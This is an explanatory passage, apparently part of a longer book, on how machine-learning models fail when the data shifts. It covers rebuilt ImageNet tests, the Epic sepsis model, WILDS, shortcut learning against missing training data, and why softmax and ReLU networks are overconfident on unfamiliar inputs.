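The mildest change of source is a second sample collected the same way as the first. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) took 10,000 new photographs, uploaded in a similar period, from Flickr, the website that had supplied ImageNet. Paid online workers again picked out the pictures that matched each label. Classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new set, with the best one falling from 82.9% to 72.2%.

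Chance could not explain the drop in accuracy, since a sample of 10,000 has a margin of error of about one point. Overuse of the old test also seems an unlikely cause. Researchers had spent almost a decade choosing designs that scored well on it, and if that were the cause, the newest models should have gained little on fresh pictures. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test went with 1.11 extra points on the new one.

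The choice of pictures mattered much more. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool and checked all the labels by hand.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the share estimated for the original pictures | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked the picture | 85% | −3.2 points |
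| The most often picked | 93% | +2.1 points |

The first set may have been harder than the original, although it was meant to be equally difficult. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that only about ten workers judged each picture, so the measured shares were noisy. The new candidates matched their labels less well on average, so a high share for a new picture was more likely to be due to luck. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop may therefore come from pictures that are also harder for people to recognise.

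### Accuracy on the line

A model's accuracy on new data can often be predicted from its accuracy on familiar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line once the researchers had stretched both axes near 0 and 100%. The fit (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. Training a model for longer, enlarging it or giving it more of the same data moved it along the line but not off it. Models built with methods much older than deep learning fell on the same line.

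Recht and colleagues had sketched how such a line could arise. Suppose each model has a skill s, and the difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Under their assumptions,

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the standard bell curve. A new test set changes μ and σ for every model alike, which produces a straight line on the stretched axes. They offered this as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

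In some important cases, a model's accuracy on familiar data does not predict its accuracy on data from a new source. One data set contains slides of breast tissue from several hospitals, and models must detect whether a patch contains tumour. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. A hospital could not tell from the published accuracy which of these models would work on its own slides.

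### Reading a plot of effective robustness

A model that sits above the line loses less than its accuracy on familiar data would predict. Researchers call the vertical distance effective robustness. For the rebuilt ImageNet, using the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to unstretched percentages, it is

effective robustness = new accuracy − (1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2)

An invented model scores 76% on the old test and 70% on the new one. The line predicts 1.11 × 76 − 20.2 ≈ 64.2% on the new test, so the model's effective robustness is 5.8 points. It loses 6 points, about half the 11.8 that a typical model with the same accuracy on the old test would lose. The best classifier of 2019 scored higher on the new test, at 72.2%, but the line predicts 71.8% for it, so nearly all of its advantage came from being a better classifier in general.

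OpenAI's CLIP models, which learned to match images with text from the web, were the first to rise well above the line on many data sets. CLIP can sort photographs into categories using only the category names, without training on labelled examples of those categories (zero-shot use). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that it shrank the gap in accuracy between ImageNet and naturally different photographs by up to 75%. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) reports that no earlier technique had consistently achieved substantial effective robustness.

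CLIP's developers reasoned that a model never trained on ImageNet cannot pick up patterns that hold only there. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that more data of the same kind leaves effective robustness unchanged, so the number of training images does not explain CLIP's advantage. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), however, CLIP did no better than standard models on artificial corruptions such as added noise. Some of the "new" test photographs may also have closely resembled CLIP's training images, which came from all over the web.

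### WILDS

Rebuilt benchmarks are convenient, but they test tasks few people need done, such as classifying Flickr photographs. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten data sets from practical applications. Five are shown here.

| Task | What is new | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Identify the altered gene from pictures of cells | Batch of experiments | 39.8% | 29.9% |
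| Find wheat heads in photographs | Region | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classify land use from satellites (worst region) | Years | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Complete computer code | Software project | 75.4% | 67.9% |

Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder for a model to detect, whatever its training data. For the wheat, cell and satellite tasks, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture of old and new sources and tested both models on the same pictures from the new source, so harder pictures cannot explain the difference in their accuracy. For tumours and code, they compared performance on different data, so some of the drop may come from harder data.

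Three training methods designed for such shifts mostly failed to beat ordinary training, and sometimes did worse. But the table does not represent typical applications, because Koh and colleagues chose data sets with large drops in accuracy. They also tried several realistic shifts that caused no appreciable loss, including recognising objects from a car in new places and judging the sentiment of reviews by new users.

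Models still lost accuracy in 2026, even when the camera stayed the same. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) compared models fine-tuned for particular wildlife cameras with a general model used without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually helped, but at six cameras it lowered accuracy by more than 10%. The paper attributes all six drops to a severe difference between the training and test pictures. The general model performed adequately on both.

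Out-of-distribution pictures also seem to cause different failures from hard ones. *OODBench* (2026), a test of models that handle both images and text, compared the patterns of loss. The patterns for different samples of hard pictures had correlations above 0.9, but the correlation between hard and out-of-distribution pictures was −0.65.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software is used in more than half of US hospitals, built a model to warn of sepsis early. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model was developed on data from 405,000 patient encounters. The model is a weighted formula, not a neural network, and it updates every patient's risk score every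 15 minutes.

Epic reported a discrimination of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, which is the probability that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside the company had tested it properly.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's discrimination was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight of them to find one case. The model caught 183 cases in which doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

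The gap came partly from differences in how sepsis was defined and timed, not only from the move to a new hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores recorded after the intervention. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong but addressed a less useful question.

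In a later study at the same hospital, the model's discrimination was 0.87 over the whole stay, but only 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.53 before a doctor had ordered a blood culture (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). The model apparently relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

Applying one method at several hospitals gives better evidence about transfer. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of the Epic sepsis model and found a discrimination of 0.65. In one of those studies, discrimination ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Pure label shift cannot produce that range, because discrimination measures how well the model separates patients with sepsis from those without it, regardless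 of how many there are of each. The patients themselves must have differed. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

Epic replaced the model with a version that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. The company said it began work on this version in February 2021, before the Michigan results came out, and released it in August 2022 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one 0.65 to 0.84.

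This is a real improvement, but false alarms are still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The threshold needed to do this varied from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases than it expected. All four systems had tuned the model first, so the study cannot show how well it would work without tuning. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

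### What is new to a language model?

The sepsis model was trained on a definite set of patients. A language model's training text is so large, and so rarely public, that outsiders usually can't check whether it contained a given question. Even with a full copy, people could reasonably disagree about whether the question was new, because the text might include a paraphrase, a translation, or the same puzzle about different animals.

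Fine-tuning restores a clear boundary between familiar and new data, but only relative to the fine-tuning examples. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned language models on as few as 128 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on other collections of sentence pairs. Those collections were out of distribution in this sense, but the models' original training data may have included similar sentences. The paper also warns against relying on a single new test set. It checks whether accuracy on two such sets rises and falls together after removing the effect of accuracy on familiar data, since a better model tends to do better on both.

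Another approach is to test models on questions written after their training data ended. In March 2025 Ivo Petrov and colleagues gave reasoning models the six problems of that year's US Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release. The best model earned 25% of the marks and the others less than 5%. The gold-medal results at that July's International Mathematical Olympiad also came from problems too new to have been memorised. But reasoning can't supply facts that are newer than the training data. If a country has changed its prime minister since the cut-off, even a model that reasons perfectly would name the wrong person without a search tool.

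Private test sets work much like the rebuilt ImageNet. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand school maths problems to match the public benchmark GSM8K and kept them private. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, which suggests that they had partly memorised the public ones, but the strongest models' scores dropped very little.

Researchers can use rare languages to test learning from scratch. Kalamang, spoken in Indonesian New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a grammar book and other materials in its prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. In 2025 Jude Khouja and colleagues respelled the words in puzzles about little-known languages, which disguised the language without changing the reasoning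 needed. Models did worse on the respelled versions, so some of their success on the originals had come from recognising the language.

Testers can be even surer that the material is new when they invent the rules, as Koplow and colleagues did with their hidden formulas in 2026. The short and long formulas were equally new to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the collapse in its accuracy on the long ones had more to do with the length of the calculation than with the novelty of the rule.

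### Moving an expert system

An expert system had no rules for a new domain, so it could not work there even with reduced accuracy. To reuse MYCIN, William van Melle removed its medical knowledge and kept the inference procedure as a separate program called EMYCIN. Specialists then had to write new rules for each subject, such as the interpretation of breathing tests.

Moving to a new hospital within the same domain was probably easier for expert systems, because a rule about which drug kills which bacterium does not depend on the make of a scanner. MYCIN did well on meningitis cases from a county hospital, but a person had summarised them first, and so had already handled many of the differences between hospitals that would be present in a neural network's raw input.

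Neural networks are easier to adapt to a new source, since engineers can often retrain them on examples from it instead of interviewing specialists for months. Lohn mentions training a model to spot pedestrians on video-game footage instead of real street scenes, with further adaptation to account for the difference. Lohn cautions that such methods fit a model to one new source and do not make it more robust to the next.

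## Do models fail out of distribution because of shortcuts or missing data?

Retraining can often restore a model's accuracy on a new source of data, but the examples it needs depend on why it failed. The model may have learned a shortcut, a feature that merely tends to accompany the right answer, although a better one was available. For example, a classifier that has learned to associate cows with grass may fail on a cow on a beach. The other possible cause is a coverage gap, where the training data contained too few cases of the relevant kind. A classifier that has never seen a yak may fail on one against any background.

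### A background that is usually right

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels using two clues, the background and the animal's shape. In the training photographs, the background indicates the right animal 95% of the time, since most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Shape does so only 85% of the time, because some of the animals are half hidden. At a new site, the backgrounds are reversed, and 95% of the cows stand on sand. If the two clues err independently, 10,000 photographs divide up like this:

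| Which clue is right? | Training photographs | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 8,075 | 425 |
| Background only | 1,425 | 75 |
| Shape only | 425 | 8,075 |
| Neither | 75 | 1,425 |

A classifier that relies on the background scores 95% in training and 5% at the new site, while one that relies on shape scores 85% in both settings.

Training reduces error on the training photographs, where the background is a better clue than shape. The two clues disagree in 1,850 of these photographs, and the background is right in 1,425 of those (77%). Even an ideal learner that could use both clues would therefore follow the background whenever they conflict. Shape would affect only its confidence, which would be 99% when the clues agree and 77% when they disagree.

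Accuracy well below chance, such as the 5% here, is a strong sign of a shortcut. A classifier with no useful information about the new site would guess correctly about half the time. One that is wrong 95% of the time must be using something closely tied to the right answer, since reversing all its answers would make it 95% accurate. A score of 50% would be less informative because it could come from a shortcut or a coverage gap. The same classifier would score 50% if the backgrounds at the new site had nothing to do with the animals.

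*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) reports a similar experiment with real networks. The networks had to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape could predict its label only 75% of the time. Each digit was red or green, and the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another, and only 10% in the test. An ordinary network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, while one given only grey digits scored about 73% in both.

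The paper proposes looking for features that have the same relation to the label in every training set, which rules out colour here. This raised the test score to 66.9%. But *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes equally simple cases where the practical version of the method finds a worse rule than ordinary training.

### Why easy features win

A network can learn a shortcut even when the intended feature predicts the answer equally well. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so they had fewer white pixels. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all predicted the answer perfectly, so nothing in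 the training pictures could have indicated that people wanted the network to use shape. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) showed that a network can favour the less accurate of two features if that feature is easier to extract. In their artificial data, one feature predicted the answer 90% of the time and the other 85%, but the less accurate feature had a signal 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the less accurate feature more than the best possible classifier would. Linear models were largely free of this bias, and adding layers to a nonlinear network made it worse.

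They found the same bias in pictures containing a coloured circle and a coloured square. When the circle was larger, a standard image classifier relied on it too heavily, even though its colour was a less accurate guide to the right answer than the square's. This may help explain why backgrounds have so much influence, since a background usually fills more of a photograph than the animal does. However, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes more available to a network as its correlation with the right answer increases, so accuracy and ease of extraction are not entirely separate.

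### Cows on beaches and pneumonia in New York

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave the best-known example of a background shortcut in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They tested a commercial image-recognition service on photographs of cows in different places. The service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for a cow in another beach scene, the closest label was "mammal".

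Those photographs only illustrate the problem. The main experiment used wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, where a classifier's error rate rose from 19% at familiar sites to 41% at new ones. The scenery did not seem to be the only cause, because cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, and the rate still more than doubled at new sites. Differences in lighting and camera angle remained after cropping, as did some background around the animal, so the experiment is weaker evidence for a background shortcut than the cow photographs suggest. *WildIng* (2026) paired the Southwest photographs with pictures from the Serengeti to study recognition across regions.

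Chest X-rays provide much stronger evidence of a shortcut. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, where most patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, but only 1.2% at the NIH. A program that ignored the images and ranked patients by hospital alone had a discrimination of 0.861 on the combined X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH.

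A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had a discrimination of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 in Indiana. It did no better within either of its own hospitals, with a discrimination of 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients. These two figures are a better measure of how well the network could read an X-ray, because recognising the hospital doesn't help to rank patients who are all in the same one. The figure of 0.931 was inflated by the many comparisons between a patient at Mount Sinai and one at the NIH, so the drop in Indiana isn't good evidence that the network lost skill in a new place.

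A network trained only to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. But when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough on their own to identify the hospital, so covering the token would not have removed the shortcut.

They then varied the strength of the shortcut while keeping everything else as constant as possible. Each version of the data had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but a different split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals.

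| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Discrimination at these hospitals | Discrimination in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more closely the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network seemed to perform on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on. The effect was similar when the NIH was the hospital with more pneumonia. This improvement clearly did not carry over to Indiana. The decline there is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays were labelled as pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

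Some shortcuts work at every hospital, so testing on data from a new hospital would not reveal them. Zech and colleagues mention that X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube used to treat it. A network that had learned to detect tubes might score well everywhere and still miss patients who had not yet been treated.

### Equally good models that fail differently

In the cow and camel example, the training data clearly favour the background. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that the data often don't favour any one solution. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data. These models may behave very differently on new data, and chance may determine which of them the developers get.

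Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. The forecaster needs to know the rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease and the number of days D for which that person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a daily rate of

β − 1/D

and the early data reveal only this difference. To take invented numbers, β = 0.5 with D = 4 gives a growth rate of 0.25, and so does β = 0.3 with D = 20. Both fit the early data equally well. But in the standard model that D'Amour and colleagues use, a four-day illness would infect about 15% of the population at the peak, and a 20-day illness about 53%.

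They found the same problem in image classifiers when they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The copies varied much less on some other corruptions, such as changes in brightness. Accuracy on corrupted pictures also varied between copies of a larger model trained on far more data.

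Medical models behaved similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on images from a camera type absent from the training data. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

If a shortcut improves accuracy on the training data, identically trained models should share the same defect. Wide variation between them suggests that different features fit the data equally well. This is more hopeful because developers may be able to pick or train a more robust model without losing any accuracy on familiar data. In the cow and camel example, by contrast, switching from background to shape lowers training accuracy by 10 points.

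### Too few examples

Some failures are easier to explain by missing data. In 2023 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many documents in language models' training text mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

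People did not find questions about rare facts harder, which suggests that the questions are not inherently more difficult. When the researchers trained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents, its accuracy on the affected questions fell. This experiment is better evidence than the correlation because it changed what the model could learn while keeping the questions the same.

Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2024 for 34 models that handle images and text. Accuracy on a concept, such as a species of bird, rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number n of training examples that contained it:

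accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. If 1,000 examples give 40% accuracy and 10,000 give 50%, reaching 60% takes 100,000. Rare concepts may therefore stay difficult even as training sets grow very large. The relation predicts that accuracy declines gradually from common concepts to rare ones, rather than dropping suddenly at a knowledge cliff.

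The evidence on CLIP, whose accuracy held up unusually well on new kinds of photographs, fits both mechanisms. In a 2022 paper on CLIP's training data, Alex Fang and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model on ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr captions. It was no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so CLIP's advantage probably came from its varied photographs and not from learning with text. That variety could have filled a coverage gap by supplying kinds of pictures that ImageNet lacks, or weakened a shortcut by showing familiar objects against unusual backgrounds.

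### Telling the two apart

Accuracy on new data often doesn't show whether a model failed because of a shortcut or a coverage gap, but changing the training can. The simplest change is to add more data from the same source. This would not help with the cows and camels, because the background would still be right in 77% of conflicts. When Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the cropped images from each camera, accuracy at new sites was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% respectively. Adding many more pictures from the same places would evidently have helped little, but adding pictures from many more places might still have helped.

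Adding counterexamples, in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer, is a more revealing test. Adding about 1,200 photographs with misleading backgrounds to the 10,000 in the example would lower the background's accuracy to just under 85% and make shape the better predictor. Ideally, the new pictures would only combine familiar animals and backgrounds in new ways. If a classifier has already seen plenty of cows and beaches, and pictures of cows on beaches fix the problem, it was probably relying on a shortcut. New combinations would not fix a failure caused by missing data, such as being unable to recognise a yak because the training set had none.

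A third test is to retrain only the network's last layer, which combines the features extracted by earlier layers into an answer. If that is enough to fix the problem, the earlier layers must already have been extracting the right feature. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tried this with Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the standard training set, the background matches the bird in all but 240 of 4,795 pictures.

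They first trained networks on versions of the dataset with different shares of matching backgrounds. The table shows each network's accuracy on its worst group, which is the type of bird, or combination of bird and background, that it classified least accurately.

| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
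| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network trained without any counterexamples did worse than chance on its worst group, which suggests a shortcut. It still recognised the birds almost perfectly against a grey background, so it had learned to tell them apart, but the background overrode what it had learned. For the network trained on the standard set, retraining the last layer on a small balanced set raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the network could no longer benefit as much from backgrounds that matched the bird.

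These networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned to recognise birds there. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image below it. When the digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and got every picture in their worst group wrong. Networks given a new last layer could still classify the harder image with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less accurately if it was a car or a truck. Mismatching the digit and the label in 1% of the training pictures was enough for a new last layer to classify cars and trucks too.

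The two causes overlap, because a shortcut survives only while counterexamples are scarce in the training data. When there are no counterexamples and the right feature is hard to learn, the network may never learn that feature properly, and retraining the last layer will not help. A network can also do worse than chance on a kind of case it has never seen. For example, if it learns to tell fish from mammals without seeing a whale, it can rely on fins and may then call every whale a fish.

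According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers still have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature, and any definition has to compare one feature with another. In practice, it may be enough to ask whether the model needs new material or only new combinations of what it has already seen.

### Shortcuts and gaps in language models

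Language models have both problems. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions differed only in their random seeds and had similar accuracy on the standard test, but they varied widely in how much they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and actual employment figures ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

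In a 2025 study, Chantal Shaib and colleagues describe a shortcut based on grammar. Some sentence patterns are common in questions about a particular subject, and a model can learn to respond to the pattern instead of the meaning. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is nonsense, but it has the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?", and a model can still answer "France".

Wrong answers to the car wash question also look like the result of a shortcut. Distance is a good guide for most errands but not for that one, just as grass helps a model recognize most cows but not one on a beach. Li, Krishnan and Padman's experiment on models' internal activity resembles the last-layer test, and its results suggest that the models had the right feature but may not have given it enough weight.

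Missing data is the more likely explanation for failures on isolated facts. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues analysed facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. Their analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model will give false answers for at least about 20% of birthdays after pretraining. Using better features would not help, because no feature predicts a stranger's birthday.

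Failures of practical knowledge are harder to classify as shortcuts or missing data. Models may leave eggshells unwashed in SIMMER's cooking plans because the recipes they learn from omit that step. But if a model correctly answered a direct question about whether dirty eggs need washing, that would suggest it had the knowledge and did not use it when writing the plan. Adding more recipes of the usual kind would probably not fix that.

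### Rules that leave out their reasons

In an expert system, a missing rule is a coverage gap. Clancey gives an example from meningitis, the disease on which MYCIN did well in tests. Unusual winds once carried a fungus from California's San Joaquin Valley to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it caused cases among people who had not been to the valley. MYCIN's rules could not diagnose such a case, but a specialist could, by reasoning that people catch the disease through contact with the fungus and that travel is only the usual way this happens.

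Expert systems did not learn shortcuts from data, but some of their rules worked like shortcuts. One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under eight. The rule left out the reason, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey points out that a physician who knows this may decide to break the rule when the infection could kill the child. MYCIN had only the child's age to go on, so it could not determine whether the infection was more dangerous than the drug.

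Another MYCIN rule applied only if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition kept the program from asking children about alcoholism, on the assumption that only adults are alcoholics, so the rule would not apply to a 16-year-old alcoholic. This is probably the closest MYCIN came to a shortcut, because age stood in for a fact that the program could have asked about directly.

The specialists who wrote these rules usually knew why they worked, and anyone with medical training could read them and spot the exceptions. A network's shortcuts are much harder to find. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients with 100% accuracy. They had to look through the X-rays by hand to notice that the two departments used different makes of scanner, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white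 reversed.

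## Why are neural networks confident on unfamiliar inputs?

A shortcut can distort a network's confidence as well as its answer. In the cow and camel example, when the background and the animal's shape conflict, the best possible classifier follows the background with 77% confidence. At the new site, the background is right in only about 1% of these conflicts, but the classifier would still be 77% confident because a single picture contains no evidence that the odds have changed.

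Networks can also be confident about pictures that belong to none of their categories. That has more to do with how a classifier calculates its confidence.

### From scores to percentages

The last layer of a classifier produces a score for each category. The softmax function then turns these scores into percentages that add up to 100:

confidence in category i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the score for category i. Suppose a photograph scores 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5, so the confidence in "cat" is 148.4 / 158.5 ≈ 94%.

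Now suppose a picture of a teapot scores 0, −3 and −4. The exponentials are 1, 0.05 and 0.02, so the confidence in "cat" is again 94%, even though every score is five points lower, which might suggest that the picture resembles none of the three animals. Lowering every score by the same amount divides every exponential by the same factor, which cancels out, so softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. At best, the result is the probability that the picture shows a cat if it shows one of the three animals. The classifier has no way to report that it shows none of them, much as MYCIN had little knowledge of its own scope. Language models use the same function to choose each word, though they can also use words to decline to answer.

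The exponential also magnifies differences. Doubling the first photograph's scores to 10, 4 and 2 raises the confidence in "cat" from 94% to 99.7%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits, when given random noise, was on average 91% confident in the digit it chose.

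### Certainty far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that many networks built from ReLUs become almost certain of their answer if the input is extreme enough. A ReLU is a unit that outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes it on unchanged.

As an invented example, a tiny network tells cats from dogs by their weight w in kilograms. Its training animals all weighed 40 kg or less. The score for "cat" is always 1, and the score for "dog" is

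0.2 × max(0, w − 3)

where the max is the ReLU.

| Weight | Score for "dog" | Confidence in "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | 0.2 | 31% |
| 8 kg | 1.0 | 50% |
| 20 kg | 3.4 | 92% |
| 40 kg | 7.4 | 99.8% |
| 500 kg | 99.4 | almost exactly 100% |

Above 3 kg the ReLU stays on, so the score for "dog" keeps rising in a straight line with weight. A 500 kg animal is probably a horse, and the network had no training examples near that weight, but this is where it is most confident that the animal is a dog.

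The general proof follows the same steps. While no ReLU switches on or off, each score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A network has a finite number of ReLUs, so the space of possible inputs divides into a finite number of regions in which this holds. Multiplying every value in an input by a larger and larger number moves the input outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex (they have no dents), so the input can't return to one it has left, and it eventually stays in one region for good. Each score then changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-rising score and the others keeps growing, and the confidence that softmax calculates for that score approaches 100%.

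The theorem applies only if all the network's parts are linear or piecewise linear, which was true of many image classifiers in 2018 but is not true of transformers. It also requires that no two categories have identical weights in the final region, because their scores would then rise together. Hein and colleagues consider identical weights very unlikely in a trained network. Finally, the input must be able to grow without limit, but a photograph's pixels have a maximum brightness.

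To see how much that last condition matters, they scaled up random noise until each of four networks was 99.9% confident. The typical scaling factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for three trained on colour photographs. They then cut the values back to the range allowed in an image, and the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the results.

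Dividing the scores by a constant would not prevent this, because the gap between them would still grow without limit. Training the networks to be unsure about noise helped in most cases. It raised the typical factor for digits from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵, but the factor stayed at 9.9 for one of the photograph networks. An older design, the radial basis function network, avoids the problem because its scores depend on the input's distance to the training examples. When an input is far from all of them, the network gives every category about the same confidence.

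The theorem is less useful for explaining mistakes on ordinary photographs. A picture of a teapot has the same range of pixel values as a picture of a cat, so it isn't extreme in the sense the proof requires. More likely, the teapot picture happens to contain features that the network uses to tell cats from other animals.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, gave early evidence that a few such features are enough to make a network confident. They started with random pictures, changed them slightly at random, and kept any change that raised a network's confidence in some category. Within 50 rounds, they had a picture for each of the ten digits that looked like static but that a network trained on handwritten digits classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

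AlexNet, with its 1,000 categories, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence was about 22%, though its confidence exceeded 99% for 45 categories. Pictures made of regular patterns fooled it much more effectively, with a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these pictures contained a feature of the category, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball".

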